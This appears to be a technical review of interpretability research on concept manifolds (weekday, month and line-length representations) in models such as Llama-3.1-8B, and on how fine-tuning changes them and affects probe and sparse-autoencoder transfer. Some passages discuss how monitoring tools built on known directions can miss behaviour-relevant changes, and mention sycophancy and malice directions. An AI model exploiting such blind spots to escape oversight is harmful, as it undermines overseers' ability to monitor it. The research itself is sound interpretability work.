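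For changes along the ring, sensitivity between the days is 3.71 times the sensitivity at the days in Llama, 6.68 times in Mistral 7B and 1.34 times in GPT-2 XL. For changes in all directions together, the ratios are only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. The steps along the ring are therefore large in Llama and Mistral 7B, but the evidence that the arcs between days lie outside the model's usual range of activations is weak in Llama and absent in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the kind of activations that real text produces.

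The steps could also arise simply because the vocabulary has names for seven days and none for anything between them. The day names seem to explain the steps only partly, since removing all 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output shrank the response but left its seven peaks. The tokens whose scores showed the sevenfold pattern most clearly were not weekday names, and their output vectors were no more similar to the weekdays' vectors than those of random tokens were.

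A stronger argument for continuity would be an input whose activation belongs between two days. Gupta and colleagues looked for one in three ways.

Chris Olah suggested that "midnight on Tuesday" might lie between Tuesday and Wednesday on the ring of weekdays. If the ring tracked time continuously, each day would occupy about 51 degrees, and a time close to midnight would lie about 26 degrees from the middle of its day. Gupta and colleagues tried 22 clock times in the sentence "It was {time} on {day}." The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Early times shift the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, as Engels and colleagues reported for phrases such as "very late on Monday". However, "very rainy" causes shifts of a similar size.

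The model represents clock time, but 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours lies outside the plane of the ring. The researchers tested which part affects the predicted hour, using prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large change off the ring, along the direction that separates late from early, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on its sign. This is good evidence that the small shifts around the ring do not encode the time of day.

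A position between Monday and Thursday might mean that the model is unsure which day is right. The researchers wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly the wording favoured each day. For days two or three apart, the activations form two groups, one on each day's spoke. More balanced wording moves them towards the centre of the ring but not around it. With days two apart, their average distance from the centre falls from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius. The centroid of both groups would lie between the days, where there are few activations, so a centroid can represent an intermediate state that hardly ever occurs.

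The two groups are too close to separate cleanly for neighbouring days. This limits the evidence, because a continuous week would most plausibly contain states between neighbours. A result from Wurgaft and colleagues does support the general picture. Llama-3.1-70B becomes less certain as the number of days it is asked to add grows, up to 20, and the weekday circles for small and large numbers stack into something like a bent cylinder. There too, uncertainty changes a coordinate other than the angle.

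In 32,799 web page excerpts, each ending in a weekday, most of the activations that appeared to lie between days were on a ring that the preceding text had shifted sideways. Activations for the same day were typically 0.65 of the ring's radius from that day's average, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart, so the arcs between days looked occupied. Gupta and colleagues replaced the last word of every excerpt with each of the other six days. The seven activations for an excerpt kept nearly the same arrangement, and the preceding text shifted them all together. After the researchers subtracted each excerpt's average, the scatter fell to 0.23 and the activations formed seven distinct clusters. This test covers only tokens that name a day, so it would not detect a model representing the night between Tuesday and Wednesday at the word "midnight".

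These tests leave little support for the idea that the model represents the week as a continuum. They do not undermine the circular order of the days or its effect on the output, and Gupta and colleagues do not claim that they do. The tests also provide little evidence about concepts that vary continuously, such as colour or the mean of a list of numbers, because weekdays are an obvious candidate for discrete states.

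### Adding months without a circle of months

The two weekday studies steered different representations. In an arithmetic question, the day's token represents the day named in the question, while the last token eventually represents the answer. When Gupta and colleagues steered the day's token, the answer changed correctly in about 70 per cent of cases up to layer 14 and in none by layer 22. Steering the last token did not work until layer 18 and succeeded in 83 per cent of cases by layer 31. The model combines the day with the number of days to add somewhere around layer 18.

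*Arithmetic in the Wild* locates this step in Llama-3.1-8B for months, weekdays and hours. The researchers trained a procedure to find a small subspace, with 8 dimensions for months and weekdays, that encodes one part of the question, such as the month. They tested it by copying only the activation's component in that subspace from one prompt to another. For example, copying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December.

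Swapping the month or the number at the last token just before the feed-forward part of layer 18 gives the predicted answer more than 95 per cent of the time. Just after it, swapping the month works about 80 percentage points less often, while swapping the answer works almost every time. The same happens with ordinary sums such as "6+8=", although less sharply. The model therefore does most of the addition in this single sublayer.

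If it added by turning a circle of months, that circle should be visible at this point. The researchers found circles at the token that names the month or day in every part of the model, but at the last token they could not find one reliably until layers 22 to 25, well after the answer had appeared. They searched only the first five principal components, so a circle elsewhere could have escaped them. The better evidence comes from swapping activations between months and ordinary sums:

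- Copying the result of "6+8=" into a question about months makes the model answer "February", because the fourteenth month is February of the next year. For months, this works about as often as the model answers such questions correctly by itself.
- Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into a sum, makes it output 14, or sometimes 114. The predicted number or its counterpart with an extra hundred appears in over 60 per cent of cases, and the swap never makes the model name a month.
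- Two questions with the answer "March" give different numbers if one sum is 3 and the other 15. On a circle with twelve positions, 3 and 15 would be the same point.

The model can compute the correct sum and still give the wrong month. It fails on questions such as "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30, but in 63 per cent of the swaps from failed questions it had computed the sum correctly.

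The addition does use circles, but they are the decimal ones that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. *Arithmetic in the Wild* attributes most of the computation to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in the sublayer. Each neuron reads two values from the activation, passes one through a nonlinear function, multiplies the two, and adds a fixed vector scaled by the product. For about 17 of the neurons in the month, weekday and hour tasks, one of the two values depends on the starting point and the other on the amount to add. The neurons fall into groups by period, and the vectors from each group add up to a vector whose angle gives the sum modulo that period. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 10 or 5, so the combined vectors should point to 72 degrees on the circle with period 10 and 144 degrees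 on the circle with period 5.

Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduces accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while zeroing all the other neurons in the sublayer reduces it only to 86 per cent. Kantamneni and Tegmark had been unable to isolate the step that combines two numbers, and these neurons are a good candidate for it in Llama. Probes fitted only to ordinary sums can also steer answers about months, weekdays and hours, but the changes had to be ten times as large as the values they replaced, so the periodic directions affect the answer without controlling it completely.

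For a question such as "What day is four days after Monday?", the three studies fit together as follows:

| Place in Llama-3.1-8B | What the activation encodes | What interventions do |
|---|---|---|
| Day's token, early layers | Monday, on a circle of days | Moving around the ring changes the output in steps |
| Last token, just after the addition in layer 18 | A sum, on circles with decimal periods | Swapping in another sum changes the answer to the matching day |
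| Last token, from about layers 22 to 25 | Friday, on a circle of days | At layer 28, moving along the curve changes the answer smoothly and in order |

Wurgaft and colleagues thus steered a circle that forms only after the model has done the arithmetic. Their result shows that the circle controls which day the model names, but it cannot show how the model found that day. *Arithmetic in the Wild* covers only forward addition in one model, and does not explain how the model converts 14 into February. A model might use the circle of months more directly to answer a question such as "How many months are there from July to September?"

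### Which claims hold for which concepts

| Concept | Ordered geometry | Causal effect | Continuity | Use in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | Yes | Yes | Evidence against | As input; the addition uses numbers |
| Months | Yes | Yes | Not tested | As input; the addition uses numbers |
| Letters and ages | Yes | Yes, near the output | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grid positions learned from a prompt | Yes | Yes, near the output | Not tested | Not tested |
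| Mean of a list of numbers | Yes | Yes, at the last layer | Supported | Not tested |
| Whole numbers | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Yes, for addition |
| Characters in a line | Yes | Yes | No values in between | Yes, for line breaking |
| Objects in the night sky | Roughly | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Confirming that a model uses a manifold in its computation is difficult because it requires finding the parts of the model that operate on the manifold. For the character count, Gurnee and colleagues identified attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that rotate one curve against another. For whole numbers, the evidence is a group of neurons in Llama. In each case, the evidence comes mainly from one model.

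A causal effect is easier to establish, but how much it shows depends on the layer. Near the output, an activation largely determines the next token, so some path through activation space is bound to change the answer from Monday to Thursday. It is more informative that the path that changes the answer in order, through Tuesday and Wednesday, lies close to the curve through the model's ordinary activations. Intervening in an early layer is a stronger test because the later layers still have to process the altered activation.

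Continuity matters when a method uses the points between concepts. A probe that detects which day a text mentions only has to distinguish seven positions, and a steering method that replaces Monday with Thursday only has to reach Thursday's position. A method that moves an activation 30 per cent of the way to the next day does depend on the points in between, and for the weekday ring in Llama's early layers, the most likely result is almost no change in behaviour.

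## What fine-tuning does to the shapes

Fine-tuning can move a concept manifold to another part of activation space without changing its shape, or it can change the shape. It can also leave the manifold unchanged but alter which of its points a prompt maps to. A probe or an SAE trained on the base model fails differently in each case, so a single measure of how much a representation has changed is a poor predictor of whether the probe or SAE will still work.

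### Four changes and how to detect them

A variant has the same width as its base model and starts from the same weights, so researchers can subtract one model's activations from the other's, prompt by prompt. For two models trained separately, the result would be meaningless. The weekday circle could change in four ways:

1. The whole circle shifts, with every activation moving by the same vector.
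2. The circle rotates, either within its own plane or out of it.
3. The circle deforms, so that some days move closer together relative to others.
4. The circle stays as it is, but the prompts occupy it differently. A delivery company might train a variant to treat weekend orders as Monday orders, and prompts about Saturday and Sunday might then land on Monday's point.

The difference of means, which is the variant's average activation minus the base model's, detects a shift. The angle between a concept's direction in the base model and in the variant detects a rotation. For a circle, the angle between the planes containing it in the two models can be used.

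Procrustes alignment detects a deformation. Put the base model's activations in a matrix A and the variant's in a matrix B, with one row per day, and subtract the mean from each. Then find the scale s and the rotation or reflection R that minimise

‖sAR − B‖²

R undoes any rotation and s undoes a uniform change in size, so whatever remains is a change of form. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the two models' tables of similarities, can be written with the same matrices:

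CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. CKA is 1 if B is a shifted, rotated or resized copy of A. It falls when prompts change places, so it responds to the fourth kind of change, but also to others.

On an ideal circle of radius 1, with one activation per day, the measures give these results:

| Change | Difference of means | Angle between planes | Variance left after Procrustes | CKA |
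|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 0.5 | 0.50 | 0° | 0% | 1 |
| Tilt by 30° around a diameter | 0 | 30° | 0% | 1 |
| Turn by one seventh within the plane | 0 | 0° | 0% | 1 |
| Flattening to half the height | 0 | 0° | 10% | 0.86 |
| Saturday and Sunday land on Monday | 0.34 | 0° | 26% | 0.74 |

None of the four measures detects the turn within the plane, even though a probe from the base model would then predict the wrong day every time. The matrix R shows the turn as a 51-degree rotation, so R is worth checking along with what remains after the alignment.

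The weekend example shows the opposite problem. The circle hasn't moved or changed its form, but three of the four measures change, two of them more than they do under flattening. The distance from the variant's activations to the base model's curve distinguishes the two cases. It is zero in the weekend example, but positive for six of the seven days after flattening, which pulls them inside the old circle. In the weekend example, an SAE feature that covers Saturday's arc would stop firing on the Saturday prompts, which is feature drift even though the geometry is intact.

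Activations also scatter around their centroids. Training can reduce this scatter without moving the centroids, so comparing only the centroids would not show the change.

CKA also helps find the layers where variants diverge. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) examines models that combine two adapters, one trained on specialist text and one on supervised examples. It uses layer-by-layer CKA, PCA and probes to trace the conflict between the adapters to the last 6 to 10 layers.

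### Month arithmetic makes existing circles sharper

The most direct evidence on a known shape comes from *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, which follows Llama-3.1-8B through training on questions such as "What month is four months after June?" The questions add between 1 and 95 months. June is month 6, so the sum in this example is 6 + 4 = 10. The base model correctly answers every question whose sum is at most 12, but only 36.3 per cent of all 1,074 questions.

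The researchers trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter on the feed-forward part of one early layer, using the 210 questions with sums up to 24. Accuracy rose to 71.9 per cent. The adapted model correctly answered all questions in the training range, 78 per cent of those with sums from 25 to 48, and 59 per cent of those with larger sums.

According to *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Llama does this addition with ordinary numbers, on circles with decimal periods such as 2, 5 and 10. For each period T, the researchers fitted two linear probes on plain sums such as "a+b=", one for cos(2πn/T) and one for sin(2πn/T), whose outputs give coordinates in a plane. They then projected the activations from the month questions into each plane, aligned an ideal ring with them by Procrustes analysis, and computed the share of the variance that the ring explains (R²).

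At layer 18, R² for the sum rose by 0.23 on average for periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and by about 0.04 for the others, including 12, the period one would expect for months. Training on months therefore strengthened the decimal method the model already had, with no sign that a twelve-position circle took over the addition. The result is less clear-cut at layer 22, where periods 14, 25 and 33 also became sharper, although they are barely detectable in the base model.

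Because the fit covers individual prompts, R² rises if the centroids form a better ring or if the prompts scatter less around them, so a rise alone doesn't show which kind of change occurred. Rotation within the plane doesn't affect R², because the alignment removes it.

It also matters which model the probes were fitted on, because probes refitted on the variant would find the circles even if the circles had moved to entirely different planes. The paper does not state which model it used for the month probes. However, one of its experiments copies coordinates from the variant's planes into the same planes of the base model, which requires a single set of probes for both. If that set came from the base model, as seems likely, the circles stayed close enough to their original planes for those probes to find them.

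### Training on the shape alone

The researchers then reversed the procedure and trained an adapter to make the circles cleaner, without ever scoring the model's answers. They chose eight planes at layer 18, for the starting month and the number of months to add, each with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. In each plane, they placed target points gᵥ on an ideal ring, lined up with the base model's own centroids. Training minimised

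average over v of ‖cᵥ − gᵥ‖² / r² + λ(q − τ)²

where cᵥ is the variant's centroid for value v, r is the size of the base model's ring, and q is the variant's scatter around its centroids divided by the base model's. The constant λ balances the two terms. The best settings put the targets 1.45 times as far from the centre as the base model's centroids and set τ to 1.25. The scatter could therefore grow, but by less than the ring, so that relative to the ring's size it would fall by 14 per cent.

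This adapter, with rank 1 and about 55,000 parameters, reached 73.3 per cent, compared with 71.9 per cent for the ordinary adapter. Both figures come from the best of many configurations, so the difference shouldn't be taken as an improvement. When the researchers instead chose the configurations by accuracy on sums from 25 to 36, both adapters averaged 62.8 per cent.

Two controls show that both the choice of planes and the placement of values within them matter. The same training in random planes gave 28.4 per cent, and training in the right planes with the values assigned to the wrong points gave 10.2 per cent, both worse than no training. Enlarging the base model's imperfect rings gave 61.9 per cent, so making the rings more regular probably helps beyond making them larger.

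This is good causal evidence that the circles matter for the task. But an adapter that changes an early layer to meet a target at layer 18 can also change much else, so the improvement may not come from the circles themselves.

### Copying the circles back into the base model

The researchers ran both models on the same questions and replaced the base model's coordinates in the eight planes with the variant's. If the cleaner circles were enough to explain the variant's improvement, the base model should have improved almost as much. But its accuracy rose only from 36.3 to 37.3 per cent, whether the coordinates came from the ordinary adapter or the one trained on geometry.

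They next looked for the directions in which the two models differ most. For every question, they subtracted the base model's activation at layer 18 from the variant's, and then found the few directions that account for most of these differences. Copying the variant's coordinates along those directions worked much better:

| Copied into the base model | Accuracy, ordinary adapter | Accuracy, geometry adapter |
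|---|---|---|
| Most changed direction | 54.1% | 49.2% |
| 4 most changed directions | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| 16 most changed directions | 65.5% | 68.9% |
| 64 most changed directions | 71.3% | 73.0% |
| 16 directions, averaged over questions with the same sum | 62.9% | 60.5% |
| 16 directions, averaged over questions with the same number of months to add | 38.5% | 22.2% |
| Nothing copied (the variant itself) | 71.9% | 73.3% |

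Sixteen directions out of 4,096 recover 82 per cent of the ordinary adapter's gain and 88 per cent of the geometry adapter's, while sixteen random directions recover almost nothing. A single direction recovers half of the ordinary adapter's gain.

Copying an average over questions with the same sum keeps most of the gain, even though it removes everything else about the question, while averaging over questions with the same number of months to add destroys the gain. The useful change in these directions is therefore mainly a better representation of the sum. The researchers conclude that the variant builds this representation outside the planes they had trained.

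The experiment doesn't establish that sharper circles are a side effect. The researchers copied the eight planes that hold the two numbers the model adds, but the rise of 0.23 in R² was for the planes that hold their sum. Copying those sharpened sum planes might have a different effect. The researchers may also have copied the planes too late. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, swapping the starting month rarely changed the answer once the feed-forward part of layer 18 had done the addition. If the researchers copied the planes after that point, the model had already done the addition without the cleaner inputs.

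Someone who monitors a fine-tuned variant through the known circles could still miss most of the change that affects behaviour, because that change can lie in other directions while the circles look the same or better.

### Line breaking improves with hardly any change of shape

The second task was to break lines at a fixed width, which Gurnee and colleagues had studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Llama-3.1-8B has a similar curve for the number of characters since the last line break. At layer 5, three principal components capture 96.8 per cent of the variance among the centroids, and in those three dimensions the curve looks like a helix that makes about one turn every 155 characters.

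The researchers trained two adapters using texts with lines of up to 150 characters. One was trained on the text itself and the other on an ideal helix. They then tested line widths of up to 300 characters and measured how many characters the first predicted line break was from the correct position. The paper states that the probes for the helix came from the base model.

| Model | Average error in characters | R² of the helix, counts 20–150 | R² of the helix, counts 20–300 |
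|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.5 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary adapter | 4.6 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Geometry adapter | 7.3 | 0.93 | 0.34 |

The ordinary adapter removed two thirds of the error and barely changed the helix. The geometry adapter improved the behaviour less, even though it made the helix far more regular. R² for the best-known shape is therefore a poor guide to how much a variant's behaviour has changed. The base model's probes fit the ordinary variant's activations slightly better than the base model's own, which is encouraging for reusing them.

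Part of the improvement may come from better inference of the line width, which is a separate quantity from the count and has its own curve in Haiku. The ordinary adapter improved most when only one to three earlier lines showed the width, with the average error falling from 32.9 to 6.8 characters.

Copying the helix coordinates from either variant into the base model reduced the error only from 13.5 to 12.9. One reason may be that the probes decode the count along directions that the base model hardly uses. For widths in the training range, deleting the three probe directions had little effect on the base model, while deleting the three leading principal components of the centroids raised the error at width 150 from 7.6 to 22.5. Both sets of directions carry the character count, but a tool built on the probe directions could keep giving accurate readings while the model relied on something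 else.

The change was also spread over more directions than in month arithmetic. At layer 5, copying the geometry adapter's 64 most changed directions recovered none of the improvement, and it took 1,024 to recover 68 per cent. At layers 14 to 20, 64 directions were enough for the same result.

The geometry adapter, which forces the shape towards an ideal, lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 65.4 to 62.5 per cent. The ordinary adapter lowered it only to 64.9 per cent. Neither kind of adapter for the month task did noticeable damage.

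### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

Both of these tasks are narrow, whereas instruction tuning changes a model's behaviour across nearly all prompts. Tiblias and colleagues compared the shapes in three small models before and after instruction tuning, again using SMDS, which scores how well a proposed shape fits. For each quantity, the table gives the base and tuned scores of the shape that best fits the tuned models. Higher scores mean a better fit.

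| Quantity and shape | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date, circle | 1.86 → 2.27 | 2.52 → 2.86 | 2.81 → 2.61 |
| Duration, logarithmic line | 2.72 → 2.94 | 2.82 → 2.72 | 2.62 → 3.27 |
| How often something happens, logarithmic line | 3.43 → 3.57 | 3.20 → 3.58 | 3.46 → 3.66 |
| Time of day, circle | 1.19 → 1.21 | 1.22 → 1.13 | 1.40 → 1.18 |
| Year of a historical event, semicircle | 0.67 → 1.99 | 1.59 → 1.89 | 0.83 → 1.87 |

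The tuned model scores higher in 11 of the 15 comparisons. Tiblias and colleagues describe the rings for dates as tighter and better formed after tuning in all three families, but the circle's score went down in Gemma, so the scores support only the claim that the rings are often tighter.

They also write that the best shape usually stayed among the base model's top three, except for durations, frequencies and historical events. But in their own scores, the logarithmic line ranks first for durations and frequencies in all six models, so those two are not exceptions.

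The historical events are an exception. The prompts say, for example, that someone was born on the day Pius X became Pope, and end with "The oldest is". At the end of the prompt, the semicircle fits the base versions of Llama and Gemma little better than it fits tuned models with shuffled labels, but it fits the tuned versions clearly. Instruction tuning may not have created the curve, since Modell and colleagues found a curve of years in GPT-2, which has had no instruction tuning. Because tuning trains the models to answer questions, they may carry the year to the last token more reliably. That would make an existing curve clearer there.

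SMDS fits a new projection for each model, so it compares only the shapes of the manifolds. The date circle could have moved to a different plane in every tuned model without changing the scores. This is a real possibility, since Tiblias and colleagues cite earlier work in which instruction tuning rotated the basis of a model's representations, and Tsatsos measured a rotation of the safety direction in distilled models. The same shapes survive instruction tuning, but this is not evidence that a date probe trained before tuning still works afterward.

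### Personality training as a shift

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found directions in the activations of chat models for traits such as sycophancy, malice and a tendency to make things up. They then fine-tuned the models on data that brought out these traits. The more a trait changed in a fine-tuned model, the further the model's average activation had shifted along that trait's direction.

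The vectors came from the models before this extra training, so training on personality data evidently moves activations along existing directions. Of the four changes, this is a difference of means, but it may be closer to a change in occupancy. A sycophantic variant could produce, for ordinary questions, the activations that the original model produced only for prompts that invite flattery. The base model's vector would then remain valid, and only the typical projection onto it would change.

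A strong correlation does not show how much of the total movement lies along the vector. Activations could shift a little along the sycophancy direction and much further in unnamed directions, as happened with month arithmetic. The traits are also single directions, so the result does not show whether a circle elsewhere in the model keeps its shape.

### New directions after LoRA training

Other work finds that fine-tuning adds structure. In *From Behavior to Geometry*, Wang, He and Ling (2026) trained LoRA adapters on word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses, such as whether "bank" means a riverbank or a lender. They found that the adapters create new directions that separate the meanings, rather than reshaping existing ones, and that these new directions are concentrated in the middle layers and at the tokens that matter most for the task.

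Wang and colleagues call this subspace extension. They use it to explain why the variants do well on texts from the field they were trained on but poorly on others. A direction the adapter has learned for separating meanings in one kind of text may not separate them in another. An adapter with several changes, including concentrating its capacity in the middle layers, did better on both kinds of text without extra training.

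This result and the sharper circles in the month task seem to conflict partly because the two studies looked for different things. The month probes measured only circles that researchers already knew about, so they couldn't detect changes in other directions. When the same researchers searched for the largest changes, they too found important ones outside the planes they had trained. The tasks also differ. Llama already adds numbers well, so a small correction to the inputs or the sum may be enough, whereas an adapter for specialised word meanings may have to draw distinctions that the base model does not make.

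Whether a direction is new is also a matter of degree. Every direction already exists in a 4,096-dimensional space, so newness depends on whether the base model's activations already varied along that direction with the word's meaning. If training amplifies a weak signal tenfold, researchers could count it as new in one study and as sharpened in another.

Added directions cause a different problem than rotated ones for tools built on the base model. If an adapter adds a vector at right angles to the weekday plane, a probe that reads the plane still works but doesn't detect that the variant now represents something else as well, and an SAE trained on the base model may have no feature for it.

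### Overall dimensionality through post-training

If fine-tuning adds directions, the activations as a whole might spread over more dimensions. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured this with a quantity called RankMe:

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the total variance along the i-th principal component. If two components share the variance equally, RankMe is 2. If one has 90 per cent and the other 10, it is 1.38. The researchers used the activation of the last token of each text, mostly at the last layer.

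During pretraining, dimensionality in the OLMo and Pythia models collapses at first, then expands two- to threefold while the models learn to reproduce short word sequences, and then contracts while they improve at using longer contexts. To study post-training, Li and colleagues used versions of Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama, from each stage of the process. Dimensionality expanded again during training on example answers and during direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning that rewards automatically checkable results, such as a correct calculation, reduced it.

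The expansion came with better performance on data like the training examples and less robustness on other data, which fits the account by Wang and colleagues. The contraction came with higher rewards and less varied answers. The researchers state the result more cautiously in another abstract of the same study, where they write that training on example answers "often" has this effect.

These figures describe the whole cloud of activations, and a concept manifold is a tiny part of it. A weekday circle occupies about two dimensions out of thousands, so RankMe could double without the circle changing, or stay constant while the circle disappears. The large principal components are not necessarily the important ones either. When the researchers kept only the ten directions with the most variance in OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 97.0 to 15.5 per cent. When they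 removed only those ten, accuracy was 96.6 per cent.

The results suggest that the type of training matters. Training on example answers and reinforcement learning appear to change the overall geometry in opposite directions, so a tool that still works after the first may not work as well after the second.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning leave different traces in the weights

The circle and helix measurements come from LoRA variants. Full fine-tuning might affect the shapes differently, since the two methods change the weights in different ways even when they achieve similar results. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared them with the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum:

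W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term reads the input along one direction vᵢ and writes to the output along another, uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* compares the singular vectors of the strongest terms in each fine-tuned matrix with those of the original matrix. After full fine-tuning, each had a close match. After LoRA, some had no counterpart, and the paper calls these intruder dimensions. The result depends on the adapter's rank. In one case, an adapter of rank 2,048 trained on mathematics had no intruder dimensions and looked much like full fine-tuning.

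LoRA variants forget less of what the base model knew than fully fine-tuned ones, and Shuttleworth and colleagues traced LoRA's forgetting largely to the intruder dimensions. Weakening these dimensions after training made the variant much better at predicting ordinary text again, with little loss on the new task.

An intruder dimension is a direction in a weight matrix, not a concept's direction in the activations. Its term in the matrix's singular value decomposition affects a concept manifold only if activations on the manifold have a component along the term's input direction, or if the term's output has a component in the manifold's subspace. Nobody in these studies measured either condition. Intruder dimensions are still a plausible source of the new directions that Wang and colleagues found, because a strong new term can add an output that no comparable term in the original matrix produced.

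The month task also suggests that full fine-tuning and LoRA can generalise differently even when they perform about equally well near their training data. Full fine-tuning of all 8 billion parameters did as well as the rank-8 adapter on sums from 25 to 48 (78.5 against 78.0 per cent), but worse on larger sums, further from the training data (42.2 against 58.6 per cent).

The difference matters more when a model is updated repeatedly. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA models accumulate intruder dimensions when they learn one task after another, and tend to perform worse in this setting. A company that keeps updating one customer's adapter with new conversations would be training in much the same way, so the results of checking the shapes after the first update might not hold after the tenth.

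## Using a base model's sparse autoencoder on a variant

Fine-tuning can cause two problems for an SAE trained on the base model. The variant's activations may contain directions missing from the SAE's dictionary, and the SAE then reconstructs those activations badly. Or the dictionary may still have the directions it needs, but different texts activate them, which makes the features' labels wrong even though reconstruction can stay good. Most tests of transfer measure reconstruction on ordinary text and conversations, so they evaluate the SAE as a tool and don't show what happens to a known shape such as the weekday circle.

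### Reconstruction error and spliced loss

The simplest test is to record the variant's activations x, pass them through the base model's SAE to get reconstructions x̂, and compute the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the mean activation. FVU is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, 1 for an SAE that always outputs the mean, and above 1 for an SAE that does worse than that.

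The other test, called splicing in the SAE, replaces x with x̂ while the variant runs, so the later layers receive only the reconstruction. Researchers then measure how much the variant's loss rises. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the variant gave to the actual next token. If the loss rises by 0.15, the geometric mean of p falls by a factor of e^0.15 ≈ 1.16.

The two tests can disagree because FVU weights every direction by its variance, whereas the loss depends on what later layers use. When Li and colleagues removed the ten highest-variance directions from OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on science questions hardly changed. An SAE that missed only those directions would have a poor FVU but barely hurt the model's performance. An SAE could also have an excellent FVU but miss a low-variance direction that the variant needs.

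### Early results on chat, mathematics and coding variants

In 2024, researchers tried this on three pairs of base and chat models: Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first-generation Gemma 2B. They trained an SAE on a middle layer of each model and then applied it to the other model in the pair. They reported the share of the loss that an SAE recovers:

(L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is the loss with the SAE spliced in, and L₀ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. In Mistral's chat model, the base SAE recovered 98.85 per cent of the loss, and the chat model's own SAE recovered 99.01 per cent.

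These percentages make both SAEs look nearly perfect because replacing an activation with zeros increases the loss so much. The chat model's loss was 1.70 normally and 10.37 with zeros, so one percentage point corresponds to a rise of about 0.087. The base SAE therefore raised the loss by about 0.100 and the chat model's own SAE by about 0.086. The gap is small, although the base SAE needed more active features per token.

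The SAEs transferred about as well between the two Qwen models. In both families, the researchers had to exclude activations with unusually large norms because an SAE from the other model reconstructs them so badly that the errors spread through the later layers. These made up fewer than 1 per cent of activations, and many were at the token that marks the start of a text. Transfer failed on Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ far more than is usual for such pairs.

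Kutsyk and colleagues (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, tested more specialised variants. They took a version of Mistral-7B trained on mathematics problems and a version of the first-generation Gemma 2B trained on Python code, and applied publicly available SAEs for the two base models:

| | Mistral-7B, base | Mathematics variant | Gemma 2B, base | Python variant |
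|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss without the SAE | 1.78 | 1.94 | 2.65 | 3.29 |
| Rise in loss with the SAE | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 4.21 |
| FVU | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 11.27 |
| Active features per token | 83 | 90 | 54 | 85 |
| Features that never fired | 0.8% | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.1% |

On the mathematics variant, FVU is ten points higher than on the base model, but splicing in the SAE raises the loss by almost the same amount as it does in the base model, so the additional reconstruction error has little effect on predicting the text. On the Python variant, the SAE fails completely on both tests. Splicing it in divides the probability of the correct token by about 67, and the squared error is 11 times the variance of the activations. Nearly half of the SAE's features never fired on the base model, but almost all of these fire on the Python variant, though mostly weakly.

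The Python variant came from Gemma's chat model, so it had gone through two rounds of fine-tuning, and the first alone had broken transfer in the earlier tests. This comparison therefore doesn't show that training on code does more damage than training on mathematics. Kutsyk's team also ran every test on the general text used to train the SAEs, so the results show how well the SAE handles ordinary text in a mathematics variant, although users would mostly give that variant mathematics.

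Kutsyk and colleagues suggest that one could predict how well an autoencoder will transfer by comparing the two models' activations. The average cosine similarity between base and variant activations was 0.965 for Mistral, where the autoencoder transferred better, and 0.669 for Gemma. These results fit the suggestion, but they cover only two cases.

### Six model pairs at three depths

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, using six base models and their chat versions: Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion. For each base model, they trained SAEs at about 35, 55 and 75 per cent of the way through the layers. Each SAE has 65,536 features and keeps only the 100 most active for any activation. The training data was 2 billion tokens of the kind of web text used for pretraining.

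A chat model usually processes conversations, so moving an SAE from a base model to its chat version changes both the model and the text. The researchers separated the two by measuring FVU in three settings:

1. The base model on web text, as in the SAE's training.
2. The base model on conversations.
3. The chat model on conversations.

Switching from web text to conversations raised FVU by about 5 per cent, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3 per cent, for a total of 7 to 8 per cent. (The paper adds these figures, so they are presumably percentage points.) Roughly two thirds of the increase therefore came from the change of text and one third from fine-tuning. Someone who tests a base SAE only on a variant's own conversations would attribute the whole increase to fine-tuning. Running the base model on the same conversations avoids this mistake.

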